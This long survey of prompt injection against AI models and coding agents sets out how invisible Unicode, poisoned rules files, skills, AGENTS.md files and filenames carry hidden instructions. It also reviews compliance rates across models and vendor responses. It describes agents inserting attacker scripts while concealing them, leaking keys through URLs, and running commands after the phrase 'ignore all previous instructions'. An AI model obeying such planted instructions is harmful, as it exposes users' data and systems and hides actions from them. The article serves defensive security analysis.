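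Graves hid an instruction in each of 30 trivia questions. The instruction told the model to reply with a particular wrong answer, so the reply showed which text the model had followed. The hidden answers were harmless, so a model had little reason to refuse on safety grounds.

One version of the instruction replaced each letter with one invisible tag character. The other wrote each letter as eight binary digits, using one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1. A 12-character instruction therefore became 12 invisible characters in the first version and 96 in the second.

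The model also received varying amounts of help. In the unhinted condition, it had no warning of hidden text. A codepoint hint in the system prompt named the invisible characters and identified them as an encoded instruction. A full hint also explained how to decode them. The last condition kept the full hint but changed the hidden text from a plain request to an order to ignore all previous instructions.

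Graves tested nine versions of each question, for a total of 270 cases. Eight versions combined one of two encodings with one of four levels of help, and the ninth was a control with no hidden text. The models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model answered with and without a tool for running Python programs, usually three times per case, which produced 8,308 outputs.

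A program then searched each output for the visible and hidden answers. An output counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one. Averaged over both encodings and all four levels of help, the compliance rates were:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
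| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made a large difference because a model could write a short program to convert dozens of invisible digits into letters, instead of converting them itself. Graves found that the compliant outputs from models with tools typically contained such programs.

A later ranking in the paper, labelled "tools ON", gives much lower figures: 47.4% for Sonnet, 30.1% for Opus, 25.0% for Haiku, 10.3% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. These are close to the midpoints between the two columns above, so the ranking appears to combine the outputs with and without tools. The order of the models is the same either way.

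### How much depended on hints

Three of the four conditions included a hint, so the averages above are misleading about the danger from an ordinary file. Without a hint, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time when it lacked tools, and rates with tools ranged from 0% to 11%.

Compliance rates were high when models had both hints and tools. Opus followed every instruction written in tag characters when given either a codepoint hint or a full hint, and 48% to 68% of those written in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of instructions in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters. Decoding instructions raised the compliance rate by 95 percentage points for one combination of model and encoding.

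Graves put the hints in the system prompt, which someone who only plants text in a document can't change. Graves calls this person a passive attacker and acknowledges that the highest rates don't apply to this case. An active attacker can also influence the surrounding prompt, for example by writing the description of a tool that the agent loads. The description could contain a decoding hint, but anyone who read it would see the hint.

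Coding agents nearly always have tools, so the 0% to 11% range is more relevant to a passive attack on them than the 1.1% limit. Even a rate of a few percent could be enough for an attacker whose file reaches thousands of agents. But the hidden instructions in this experiment were only to give a wrong trivia answer. A model might be less likely to follow an instruction to run a command or send a password somewhere.

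### Reading an instruction and choosing to follow it

The hinted conditions used the system prompt, normally the most trusted part of the input, to tell the model that the question contained a hidden instruction. Complying was therefore not clearly a mistake, since a model could reasonably infer that the developer wanted it to decode the instruction and follow it. For this reason, Graves treats these results mainly as a measure of how well models can decode hidden text, and uses the unhinted results to measure how readily they follow it without being told it is there.

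The compliance rate probably understates models' ability to read hidden text, though, because a model that decoded the instruction but still answered the visible question received the same grade as one that failed to detect the instruction. An experimenter could separate the two cases by asking the model to write out the hidden text without following it.

The grading program also made mistakes. On the control questions, which had no hidden text, the models scored between 62% and 90%. Haiku's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had tools, which Graves attributes to the program misgrading long replies. The program may have missed some compliant replies for the same reason.

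The order to ignore previous instructions changes the wording but not the encoding, so it offers some evidence about whether the models are willing to obey. Compliance fell from 32.0% with the plain requests to 23.9% with the order for Opus, and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2. Graves suggests that training had taught these models to resist the familiar language of an attack. For Sonnet, compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, possibly because the forceful wording strengthened its tendency to follow instructions.

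The comparison isn't quite fair, because the order always came with a full hint, while the figures for plain requests appear to include the unhinted questions, on which models rarely complied. The models' overall rates fit this interpretation, since they match an average that counts the plain requests three times as heavily as the order. Sonnet may therefore have complied more often with the order simply because it had more help. Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less often with the order despite the extra help, so the imbalance strengthens the evidence from their results. They probably decoded at least some of the orders and declined to follow them.

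### Why the companies' models differed

Graves also compared the two encodings, combining the results with and without tools:

| Model | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Graves concludes that OpenAI's models decode zero-width characters, while Anthropic's respond more to tags. This describes GPT-5.2 and Opus well, but Haiku did slightly better with zero-width characters, and GPT-4o-mini rarely followed instructions in either encoding. With only five models from two companies, it is hard to tell whether a difference reflects the company or the individual model.

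Graves proposes that the pattern arises because the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently. OpenAI's might have separate tokens for zero-width characters but merge tag characters, and Anthropic's might do the reverse. Graves did not inspect the tokenizers and presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Merging would not by itself delete the hidden text, because a byte-level tokenizer's output can be converted back to the original bytes. But it could make the text harder for a model to interpret if the merged tokens were rare in its training data.

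Another possible explanation is that OpenAI filtered out the tags. Candid.Technology, summarising an Ars Technica article of October 2024, reported that the ChatGPT website no longer processed the hidden characters and that OpenAI's API had stopped doing so more recently. If the API removed the tags, the models could not recover them even with a full hint or a Python tool. This would fit the 0.1% rate for both OpenAI models, and the result would then be weak evidence about whether the models themselves can read tags.

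OpenAI could instead have trained its models to ignore tags, which might produce equally low rates. A simple check would be to send the same question with and without tag characters and compare the input token counts the API reports. If the counts matched, filtering would be the likelier explanation.

### Results from other and newer models

Tests of chat products have found different weaknesses than Graves's experiment did, partly because a product includes more than its model. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reported in October 2025 that FireTail, a security company, had found Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable to tag characters, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted them. The result for Claude doesn't contradict the high rates that Graves found, because those depended on hints and came from the API.

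In a later test, FireTail (2026) hid text in emoji. This worked on Gemini on the first attempt and on Grok on the second, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. DeepSeek had failed with tags but resisted the emoji method, which suggests that protection against one hidden encoding doesn't reliably predict protection against another. FireTail's table gives only a pass or fail for each product, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

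Newer models have since superseded all five that Graves tested. Experiments from June and November 2026 help show whether newer assistants obey hidden text, but they don't test whether the models can decode invisible Unicode characters.

In June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested the standard chat versions of 12 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each received a web page with a hidden note instructing AI assistants to recommend a particular pair of earbuds. One assistant obeyed and three warned the user. The testers deliberately made the note easy to recognise as an instruction, so the low success rate may not hold for subtler wording. An assistant that silently ignores such a note protects the user from the instruction but leaves them unaware that someone has tampered with the page.

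*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes a test in which the hidden text didn't look like an attack. Claude and Codex had to prepare worked answers to an algebra quiz in a PDF. One version contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but readable by software that extracted the file's text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Training a model to resist orders such as "ignore all previous instructions" might not have prevented this, because the hidden problem looked like part of the work the user had requested.

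## What happened when hidden instructions were placed in files that agents trust?

An instruction that an attacker hides in a rules file, an AGENTS.md or a skill can pass for part of the job, as the hidden algebra problem did, because these files exist to tell an agent how to work. From early 2025, security researchers tested commercial coding agents by hiding text in these files, as well as in ordinary files and GitHub issues. The agents often obeyed, and the companies disagreed about who should prevent these attacks.

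### Why instruction files matter more than ordinary files

An agent opens most project files only if the task calls for them, but its harness loads instruction files automatically. Skills are loaded automatically only in part. A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, explains how to do a particular job, such as checking code for security flaws. Johann Rehberger explains in *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on Embrace The Red, that every skill's name and description go into the system prompt from the start, but the rest is loaded only when the agent or the user invokes the skill.

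Instruction files also have more authority, since they would be useless if the model treated them purely as data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill's description can fit one purpose while its body gives instructions for another. The model has to detect the mismatch.

A bad instruction file can also reach many people. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends that a team keep a single CLAUDE.md in its Git repository that everyone contributes to. One hidden line in that file would reach every colleague's agent. People also share rules files and skills through public collections. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security firm AIR published a harmless fake skill that got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents.

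### The Rules File Backdoor

Pillar Security, an AI security company, reported an attack on two popular coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a rules file that looked harmless but contained an additional instruction in invisible characters. Cursor loads rules files from a folder inside the project.

The visible text instructed the assistant to follow good practice for web pages, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*. The hidden text instructed it to add a script from an outside website to the end of every file and not to mention the addition. The hidden text also included a claim that company policy required the script for security.

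Pillar's researchers then asked for a simple web page. Both assistants produced a page that included the attacker's script, and neither mentioned the script in its chat reply.

Each assistant only had to write the page that the developer wanted. Neither had to run a command, which might have triggered a request for permission, so the remaining safeguard was the developer's own review. The developer could have caught the script, because it was ordinary visible code in the finished page. But developers often load outside scripts deliberately, and someone skimming a page they hadn't written could easily mistake this one for a normal part of it.

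Karliner demonstrated that the attack could work but gives no success rate. The encoding is also unclear, because Karliner says that zero-width joiners and bidi controls hid the text, while the article's references are about tag characters.

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it kept that position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. Pillar reported the problem to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

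The rules file was harder to review than the code. Karliner found that the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve proposed changes. A stranger could therefore have contributed a poisoned file even to a project with careful maintainers, and Karliner warns that the instructions would often survive when someone forked (copied) the project.

On 1 May GitHub (2025) announced that its website would show a warning on any file containing hidden Unicode text, and linked to Pillar's article. The warning helps people who read the file on github.com, but GitHub didn't mention any change to the text that Copilot receives. Cursor doesn't appear to have changed its position publicly since March 2025.

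### Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Jules

In August 2025 Rehberger published a series of reports called the Month of AI Bugs, three of which described attacks using instructions written in tag characters. None of the three attacks needed an instruction file. Two of the agents ran commands the attacker chose, and the third leaked a password-like key.

The leak happened in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how hidden text made Amp search for a secret key on the user's computer and put it into a web address. When Amp opened the address or displayed an image from it, the key went to whoever controlled the site. Rehberger describes the text carrying the instruction only as "seemingly harmless". A short visible phrase before the hidden part made the attack more reliable but also gave an attentive reader something to notice.

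Rehberger doesn't say what Amp asked the user to approve, but recommended that Amp ask before visiting unfamiliar websites. Sourcegraph received the report on 14 June 2025 and quickly fixed the problem. As far as Rehberger could tell, Amp now cleans the input before the model receives it.

Amazon Q Developer is a Visual Studio Code extension that had more than a million downloads at the time. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an attack that hides instructions in an ordinary file the user asks the agent to work on. Amazon Q followed the instructions. It also had a separate flaw, which Rehberger covered in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, that let it run certain commands without asking the user. The hidden instructions could therefore start any program on the developer's machine. The attack was less reliable than one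 in visible text because the Claude model behind Amazon Q sometimes refused.

Rehberger contacted Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 5 July. AWS reported the problem as resolved by 8 August, and said it would publish neither an advisory nor a CVE. Microsoft had issued a CVE for a flaw in GitHub Copilot with the same impact.

AWS later published an advisory, still without a CVE. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), dated 7 October, says that an update on 17 July made the agent ask for confirmation before running the commands in question. It adds that the attack required an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file. The advisory acknowledges that invisible characters could disguise the commands, but doesn't say that Amazon Q now removes these characters. The update may therefore stop the commands while the hidden text still reaches the model.

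Jules, Google's agent, can work on GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, an issue contained a visible request to add a comment to the program's main function, along with hidden instructions to add an extra function and to compile and run the program. Jules drew up a plan, which the system approved automatically, and then carried it out in full.

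A person could have spotted the attack by reading Jules's plan. The hidden characters didn't appear on screen, but the expanded steps of the plan described the extra function and the request to run the code. Automatic approval removed the pause in which someone might have read those steps.

Rehberger told Google in February 2024 that hidden text influenced Gemini models, and Google accepted this as a valid bug. The models weren't very good at following such text then, but they improved with Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and Rehberger reported the attack on Jules that May. When the post appeared in August, Rehberger knew of no mitigation in the model or the API, so any product built on Gemini could have the same weakness.

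Google's position had hardened by October 2025, at least for Gemini in its office products. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that Google dismissed FireTail's findings about tag characters as social engineering (manipulating people) and planned no fix. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection in general isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google does not appear to have announced a fix for the attack on Jules.

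### Hidden text in skills

Rehberger's February 2026 work on skills again used tag characters in instruction files. For the main demonstration, Rehberger added one invisible instruction to a skill about security best practices from OpenAI's curated collection. Anyone who opened the altered file would have seen only OpenAI's text. When a user invoked the skill in Claude Code, the agent printed a test phrase, then downloaded a script from a website and ran it.

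Claude Code was set to approve shell commands automatically. With the usual settings, it would probably have asked the user first, and a request to download and run a script would have looked odd in a conversation about good security practice. Rehberger also got the attack to work in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

When Rehberger repeated the demonstration on 10 February, about a week after it had worked, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. A check of Claude's website around the same time found no such protection for skills, which suggests that Anthropic had changed Claude Code itself rather than the underlying model. Rehberger couldn't tell whether the change was deliberate, and Anthropic does not appear to have explained it.

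### How the responses compare

| Product | Where the hidden text was | Human check in the demonstration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Rules file | Developer's review of the finished code | Users' responsibility |
| GitHub Copilot | Rules file | Developer's review of the finished code | Users' responsibility; warning on github.com since 1 May 2025 |
| Amp | Text that the agent processed | None described | Fixed, apparently by cleaning the input |
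| Amazon Q Developer | Ordinary file | None for the commands used | Reported as fixed by 8 August 2025, without a CVE; advisory in October dated the fix to 17 July |
| Google Jules | GitHub issue | Plan approved automatically | No mitigation in the model or API by August 2025, according to Rehberger |
| Claude Code | Skill | Shell commands approved automatically | Detected and refused the demonstration by 10 February 2026 |

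These measures would not all stop the same attacks. Amp apparently cleans the input, which keeps the hidden instruction from reaching the model. AWS asks for confirmation later, and only for commands, so it wouldn't stop an agent from adding a malicious script to a web page, as in Pillar's demonstration. GitHub's warning helps only if someone opens the file on the website.

### Who is responsible for stopping it?

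Rehberger directs much of his criticism at the companies that make the models. By August 2025 all the major ones had long known about tag characters, most of them for more than 16 months. A filter in a model's API would protect every product that uses that API, and OpenAI had already added one.

Anthropic didn't accept that this was a security problem. It said it was "unable to identify any security impact", according to a news report about Amazon Q reposted by CISO2CISO. Anthropic gave no further reasons in the quoted reply. It could argue that reading an invisible sentence harms nobody until a product combines the model with untrusted text and powerful tools. This is true, but less convincing because Anthropic also sells such a product, Claude Code.

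AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* advises application makers, which here means the makers of the harness, to remove tag characters before the text reaches the model. The main drawback is that a few flag emoji turn into plain black flags, which AWS considers unimportant for most businesses. Harness makers are well placed to do this because the harness handles all the project's text and controls the tools. Sourcegraph's quick fix also suggests that it needn't be difficult. But every harness maker has to know about the problem and get the filter right.

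Cursor and GitHub argued that the user is responsible. AWS's advisory also refers to "shared responsibility", under which customers choose controls that suit their situation. Users do decide which rules files to install, which projects to open and whether to let an agent act without asking. GitHub's argument is reasonable for code that a developer can read before accepting it.

Making users responsible for review works less well for the instruction file, because they can't review text that their software doesn't display. In Pillar's demonstration, the hidden text also kept the assistant from mentioning what it had done. GitHub had given users this responsibility, but it in effect accepted that they needed help when it added a warning to its website.

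### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Researchers staged all the cases above, and there is little evidence that criminals have done the same to coding agents. Rehberger scanned the skills in OpenAI's collection and in the public hub for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Both contained some invisible characters, mostly from emoji, but none that spelled out instructions.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes the largest search, which covered the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most-starred projects on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of them and decoded every case by hand. Only one contained an instruction aimed at agents reading the page. It told them to praise a particular contributor's work and keep the instruction secret, and Nakibly and Babo didn't class it as an attack.

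They also searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks on agents, all hidden in HTML comments, which GitHub does not display. But their detector looked only for HTML comments there, so it would have missed invisible Unicode like that in the issue Rehberger gave Jules. They also didn't search instruction files such as AGENTS.md. Their results show that invisible Unicode attacks are rare in popular READMEs, but not how common they are in the places where Pillar and Rehberger put them.

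Some evidence suggests that people have hidden instructions in real skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) sets out eight categories of threat, based on a manual review of hundreds of skills. It lists instructions hidden in Unicode among its examples of prompt injection, but the list doesn't show how many skills used this method or whether any harmed someone. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) followed an analysis of 35,878 skills, but a skill can hide an instruction from a reviewer without invisible characters, for example by encoding it or burying it in a long file.

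Criminals have used tag characters against other kinds of agent. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails impersonated a cybersecurity company and contained false invoices for around $88,000. They also contained an instruction, written in tag characters, for any AI agent that read or summarised the recipient's mail.

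Confirmed attacks through instruction files have succeeded, or nearly succeeded, without invisible text. On the same day in October, the company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder, as David (2026) recounts in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. The file told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it blocked the installation before any code ran but couldn't determine how the file got there.

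Anyone who opened that file could apparently have read the instruction. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* describes 13 kilobytes of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, the attacker presented the installation as a step to complete before the user's task, relying on people not to read that far. According to Forever Security, about half of its customers had started a coding agent in their Downloads folder, where an agent could load such a file automatically.

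Malicious skills have reached far more people. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* cites a coordinated campaign in February 2026 that targeted users of Claude Code and OpenClaw with more than 30 skills. In August, Zenity Labs uncovered another campaign, in which attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords and other credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one group of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times. Microsoft and Vercel, which runs the registry, removed the malicious skills, but users still had to delete the copies they had installed.

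Amazon Q was also the target of a real attack in July 2025, the same month AWS was dealing with Rehberger's report. The attack did not use hidden text. AWS (2025) says someone obtained an access token and put malicious code into the extension's public repository, and the code then shipped in an official release. A syntax error kept it from running.

### How much depends on the model and on automatic approval

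Rehberger reports individual successes, usually after some rewording, but gives no success rates. Larger tests with instruction files show big differences between models. *Skill-Inject* (2026) tested skills with added instructions that could be legitimate or harmful depending on context. Three of OpenAI's coding models, all now superseded, carried out these instructions more than 65% of the time. A security warning in the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more cautious but had little effect on one of the OpenAI models.

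*Poisoned Skills* (2026) found that malicious skills succeeded 45% of the time on average, with a roughly fivefold difference between the most and least vulnerable models. Adding zero-width characters did not make the attacks more successful than plain text. This fits the attacks found so far, since an attacker who expects nobody to read the file has little need for invisible characters.

The location of the text may matter as much as the model. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks from issues and pull requests against five models from 2026. Four never complied, and the fifth, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, complied in eight cases. When Forever Security tested files like the one it had found, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code did so in about half, according to rulestack (2026), in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*.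 The two sets of tests used different wording and harnesses, so the gap can't be attributed to location alone, but it is what one would expect if models give more weight to instruction files than to a stranger's bug report.

Automatic approval made the most serious demonstrations possible. Jules's plan, Claude Code's shell commands and Amazon Q's supposedly safe commands all went ahead without a person approving them. The attackers on GitHub seem to understand how much this matters. Nakibly and Babo found one README with instructions for agents to download and run a long series of programs "without asking the user for confirmation".

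## Can a filename alone act as an instruction to the model?

A filename can reach the model sooner than an instruction hidden in a rules file or a skill, which the model receives only when the agent loads the file's contents. Some harnesses give the model a list of the project's files before the agent opens any of them, so if someone uses an English sentence as a filename, the model receives that sentence. In October 2025 the security company Tenable showed that two commercial coding agents would act on such a filename. Microsoft, which is responsible for one of the agents, denied that this was a vulnerability.

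### How a folder listing becomes part of the prompt

A list of filenames can introduce a model to a project in a few hundred tokens. It can show which programming language the project uses, where the tests are and which file probably answers the user's question. Roo Code's automatic file list serves this purpose.

In *Takedown* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues at KAIST intercepted the prompts that eight widely used coding agents sent to their models. Three agents always included a folder listing, and the other five included one only after a further step, such as a tool call to list a folder. The researchers did not name the agents because the companies were still handling the team's reports.

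Lee and colleagues consider filenames a more practical route for an attacker than file contents. Contents enter the prompt only if the user views the file or the agent reads it, and five of the eight agents needed the user's approval to read a file. An automatic listing puts filenames in the prompt without either step. It also covers subfolders, so the file can be anywhere in the project.

The file can come from outside the project through a Git submodule, a separate project that Git places inside another one, often because the main project uses its code. Lee and colleagues built a harmless project with a malicious submodule containing a file whose name was an instruction. When the user started any task, one of the agents sent the model a listing that included this name. The agent then ran the attackers' command without asking the user, because it left the model to decide which commands needed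 approval.

People also put instructions in filenames for honest reasons. "README" is an instruction, and programmers sometimes put warnings against editing in the names of generated files. A useful agent should take such names into account, so a harness can't discard every name that contains an instruction.

### Tenable's two demonstrations

Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a test of Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, using version 1.10.7 and the SWE-1 model. The researchers put a text file in a new folder and used its name to ask any AI assistant to open the file and follow the instructions inside. Those instructions were to run a supposed connectivity test by visiting an outside website with details such as the username and the contents of the current file in the web address, and to tell the user as little as possible about the test.

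The researchers opened the folder in Windsurf, confirmed that they trusted its authors and asked for help getting started. Windsurf followed the instructions and sent the information. Its tool for reading web pages needed no approval, so the user had no further chance to stop the transfer.

Windsurf had added the filename to the user's own message, which has more authority than a tool's output. This may have given a stranger's words more weight than if the agent had found them by listing the folder itself.

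The second advisory, Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, covers version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat, an extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), with Claude Sonnet 4. The filename was almost the same as in the first advisory, but this file contained instructions for the agent to run a setup script before doing what the user wanted. The script sent a system file to an outside website. Any message from the user, even a greeting, could trigger the attack.

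Some steps in the Copilot test needed the user's approval. Tenable doesn't list them, but running the script was apparently one, because the company argues in its advisory that a user might approve it in a hurry and that many projects do have a setup script. The researchers also tried a version without the script, in which the agent contacted the website directly. They describe a trade-off between the number of files an attacker has to add and the number of actions the victim has to approve.

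The Copilot attack sometimes failed. Tenable gives no success rate but suggests that randomness in the model's output or some other protection caused the failures. The attack used Claude Sonnet 4. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found this model the most resistant in tests of Copilot Chat, although attackers could still trick it reliably.

Copilot Chat had escaped the filename, meaning it marked certain characters so that a program would treat them as ordinary text. Escaping works on software with fixed rules, where it can, for example, stop a quotation mark inside a name from ending the name early. But it leaves the words in place, so the model could still read them.

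In both tests, the filename only got the agent to open the file, which contained the harmful instructions. The name may have made little difference in Windsurf, since an agent helping someone get started would probably open a few text files anyway. It mattered more in Copilot, where the user only said hello and gave the agent no reason to open anything. In Lee and colleagues' test, though, the name contained the whole instruction, so a filename alone can be enough to instruct an agent.

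### Why Unicode filtering cannot remove these names

Tenable's filenames contain only ordinary letters, spaces and punctuation. A filter that deletes tag characters, zero-width characters and bidi controls would leave them unchanged, and a check for look-alike letters would not flag them. Anyone who looked at the folder could read the whole sentence in the filename, so the attacker relies on people not checking every name in a project that may have thousands of files.

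A filename that instructs the model also poses a different problem from one that a shell or another program runs as a command. AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) describes a flaw of the second kind in Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, where specially crafted folder names could inject commands. A programmer can fix such a flaw by making the software treat the name strictly as a name. When a filename is a sentence addressed to the model, the harm comes from what the words mean, and no rule about characters can separate a malicious request from a helpful "README".

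A harness could leave filenames out of the prompt until the model requests them, as five of the eight KAIST agents did. But this only delays the problem, because an agent often has to list folders to do its work. The harness could also label the names as untrusted data, but models may still follow instructions in text labeled this way.

Tenable suggested that Windsurf ask for the user's approval before its agent reads a web page. The model would still have received the malicious filename, but it could no longer have sent the data without the user's knowledge. AWS had already made a similar change to Amazon Q.

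### The dispute over Workspace Trust

When someone opens a new folder in VS Code, the editor asks whether they trust whoever wrote the files. Microsoft calls this feature Workspace Trust, and Windsurf has it too. On 3 October 2025, Microsoft told Tenable that Copilot's behaviour fitted the intended design of Workspace Trust and was not a security vulnerability, so the Copilot advisory states that there will be no fix. Windsurf believed the feature partly solved the problem, but told Tenable in September that it was still considering a solution.

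Tenable objected that Windsurf's AI chat doesn't work at all if the user refuses to trust the folder, so anyone who wants to use the assistant has to agree.

Microsoft has a reasonable argument if the whole project is malicious. Many projects contain scripts that developers routinely run, so trusting a malicious project is dangerous even without an agent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe someone who controls the whole project as a relatively strong adversary. In the Copilot test, a developer might well have run the malicious setup script without the agent's prompting.

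The argument is weaker when only part of the project is malicious. A user may have good reason to trust the main authors without knowing who wrote each submodule, and files can arrive after the user answers the question. Microsoft, in its reply, refers to a user who manually adds a malicious file, but Tenable points out that an attacker could put the file in a repository before the victim copies it. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how a website can place an instruction file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

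A developer can trust a folder's authors without agreeing to let them direct the agent. In the Windsurf test, the agent ran no code from the project. The user lost data by asking for help in a folder that contained a text file, and even a careful developer might not expect that to be dangerous.

Tenable's objection also has limits. Refusing trust does protect the user from this attack, because it switches off the assistant, which then can't follow a filename. A cautious user could look through the project before turning the assistant on, but they would have to do so without the assistant's help, and they could easily miss one name in a large project. Workspace Trust has no middle setting that lets the agent explain an unfamiliar project but stops it from running commands or contacting websites.

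Other companies have taken a position like Microsoft's. Lee and colleagues say vendors dismissed some of their reports as intended behaviour, largely because the user has to start the attack. The researchers reply that users start it by doing normal things, such as copying a repository.

### Theia and Kiro

The Eclipse Foundation did treat the same behaviour as a vulnerability in Eclipse Theia, an open-source framework for building code editors. *Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features* explains that the victim only had to copy a malicious repository, open it and send the AI a message. Instructions in a folder's name could then make the agent leak data through an image's address or run a command. Running a command also required a settings file in the project that turned off confirmation.

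Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names* says the flaw arises because the agent fails to distinguish file and directory names from system instructions, and lists all versions before 1.71.0 as affected. The flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-44688 in June 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-44688* (2026) rates its severity 8.4 out of 10 under CVSS, the usual scoring system for security flaws.

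Tenable gave the Windsurf flaw, CVE-2025-36730, a CVSS score of only 4.6. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025) puts it in the same category of weakness as the Theia flaw. Tenable and Eclipse rated the two flaws the same on how easy the attack is and what the user has to do. Their scores differ only because Tenable rated the expected harm low and Eclipse rated it high. Most of the danger therefore depends on what the agent can do after reading the filename.

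Theia 1.71.0 turned off AI features in untrusted workspaces, which blocked the related attack that leaked data through images, according to Lutra Security's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-22551* (2026). Microsoft was defending the same safeguard. Earlier versions of Theia had let the AI chat work in folders that the user hadn't trusted, so even someone who agreed with Microsoft could call that a vulnerability. This safeguard no longer protects users once they accept the folder.

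An attack on Kiro also worked whether or not the user trusted the workspace. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how instructions in a folder name made Kiro send the contents of local files to an attacker's website. Mindgard, the AI security company that found the flaw, tested version 0.7.45 on Windows. According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), the user had to open the project through a workspace file and then send any message. The agent copied sensitive information into Kiro's settings, and another feature then used those settings to contact the website.

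Mindgard reported the flaw on 11 December 2025, and Amazon says it fixed the problem in an update on 15 January. Windsurf doesn't appear to have announced a fix. Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists none. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* still counts filenames among the inputs Windsurf doesn't check, but it cites the original CVE rather than a new test.

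### How well other tests support the finding

Tenable repeated the Copilot attack with a newer version of the extension in September 2025, and again on 20 October. Two days later, Microsoft said it was sharing the information with its engineers.

The evidence from other products comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested the malicious submodule, and from Mindgard, which produced both 2026 cases. Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) identifies Piotr Ryciak, who reported the Theia flaw, as a member of its staff. Together the three teams got the attack to work in at least four products, so it isn't specific to one harness. They didn't measure how often it succeeded, and newer models may be harder to fool than Claude Sonnet 4 or SWE-1.

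Studies that compare injection locations have concentrated on text other than filenames. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tests instructions in source code, data files, documentation, the user's prompt and a tool's description. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a defence for coding agents, lists five sources of untrusted text: README files, AGENTS.md, skills, source files and tool output. A folder listing that the agent requests would count as tool output, but one that the harness adds automatically doesn't fit any of the five.

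There are no confirmed reports of criminals using this method against coding agents. OpenCVE's entry for the Windsurf flaw lists only a proof of concept, but that assessment was made the day Tenable published its advisory. Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub did not cover filenames, so it would have missed such an attack.

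## How can a file or branch name run a command or point to the wrong file?

Tenable's filenames worked because a model followed the words in them, but a name can also do harm through software that doesn't interpret language. If a harness or script pastes a name into a command, the shell may run part of the name as a separate command. If a safety check compares names as plain text, it may let through an alternative spelling that the operating system treats as the name of a protected file.

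Both are ordinary programming errors. An attacker can exploit the error in the command without manipulating the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would offer no protection. To exploit the error in the check, the attacker may still need a prompt injection to make the agent write to the file, but the check then fails to block the write.

### Why Unix-like systems accept almost any name

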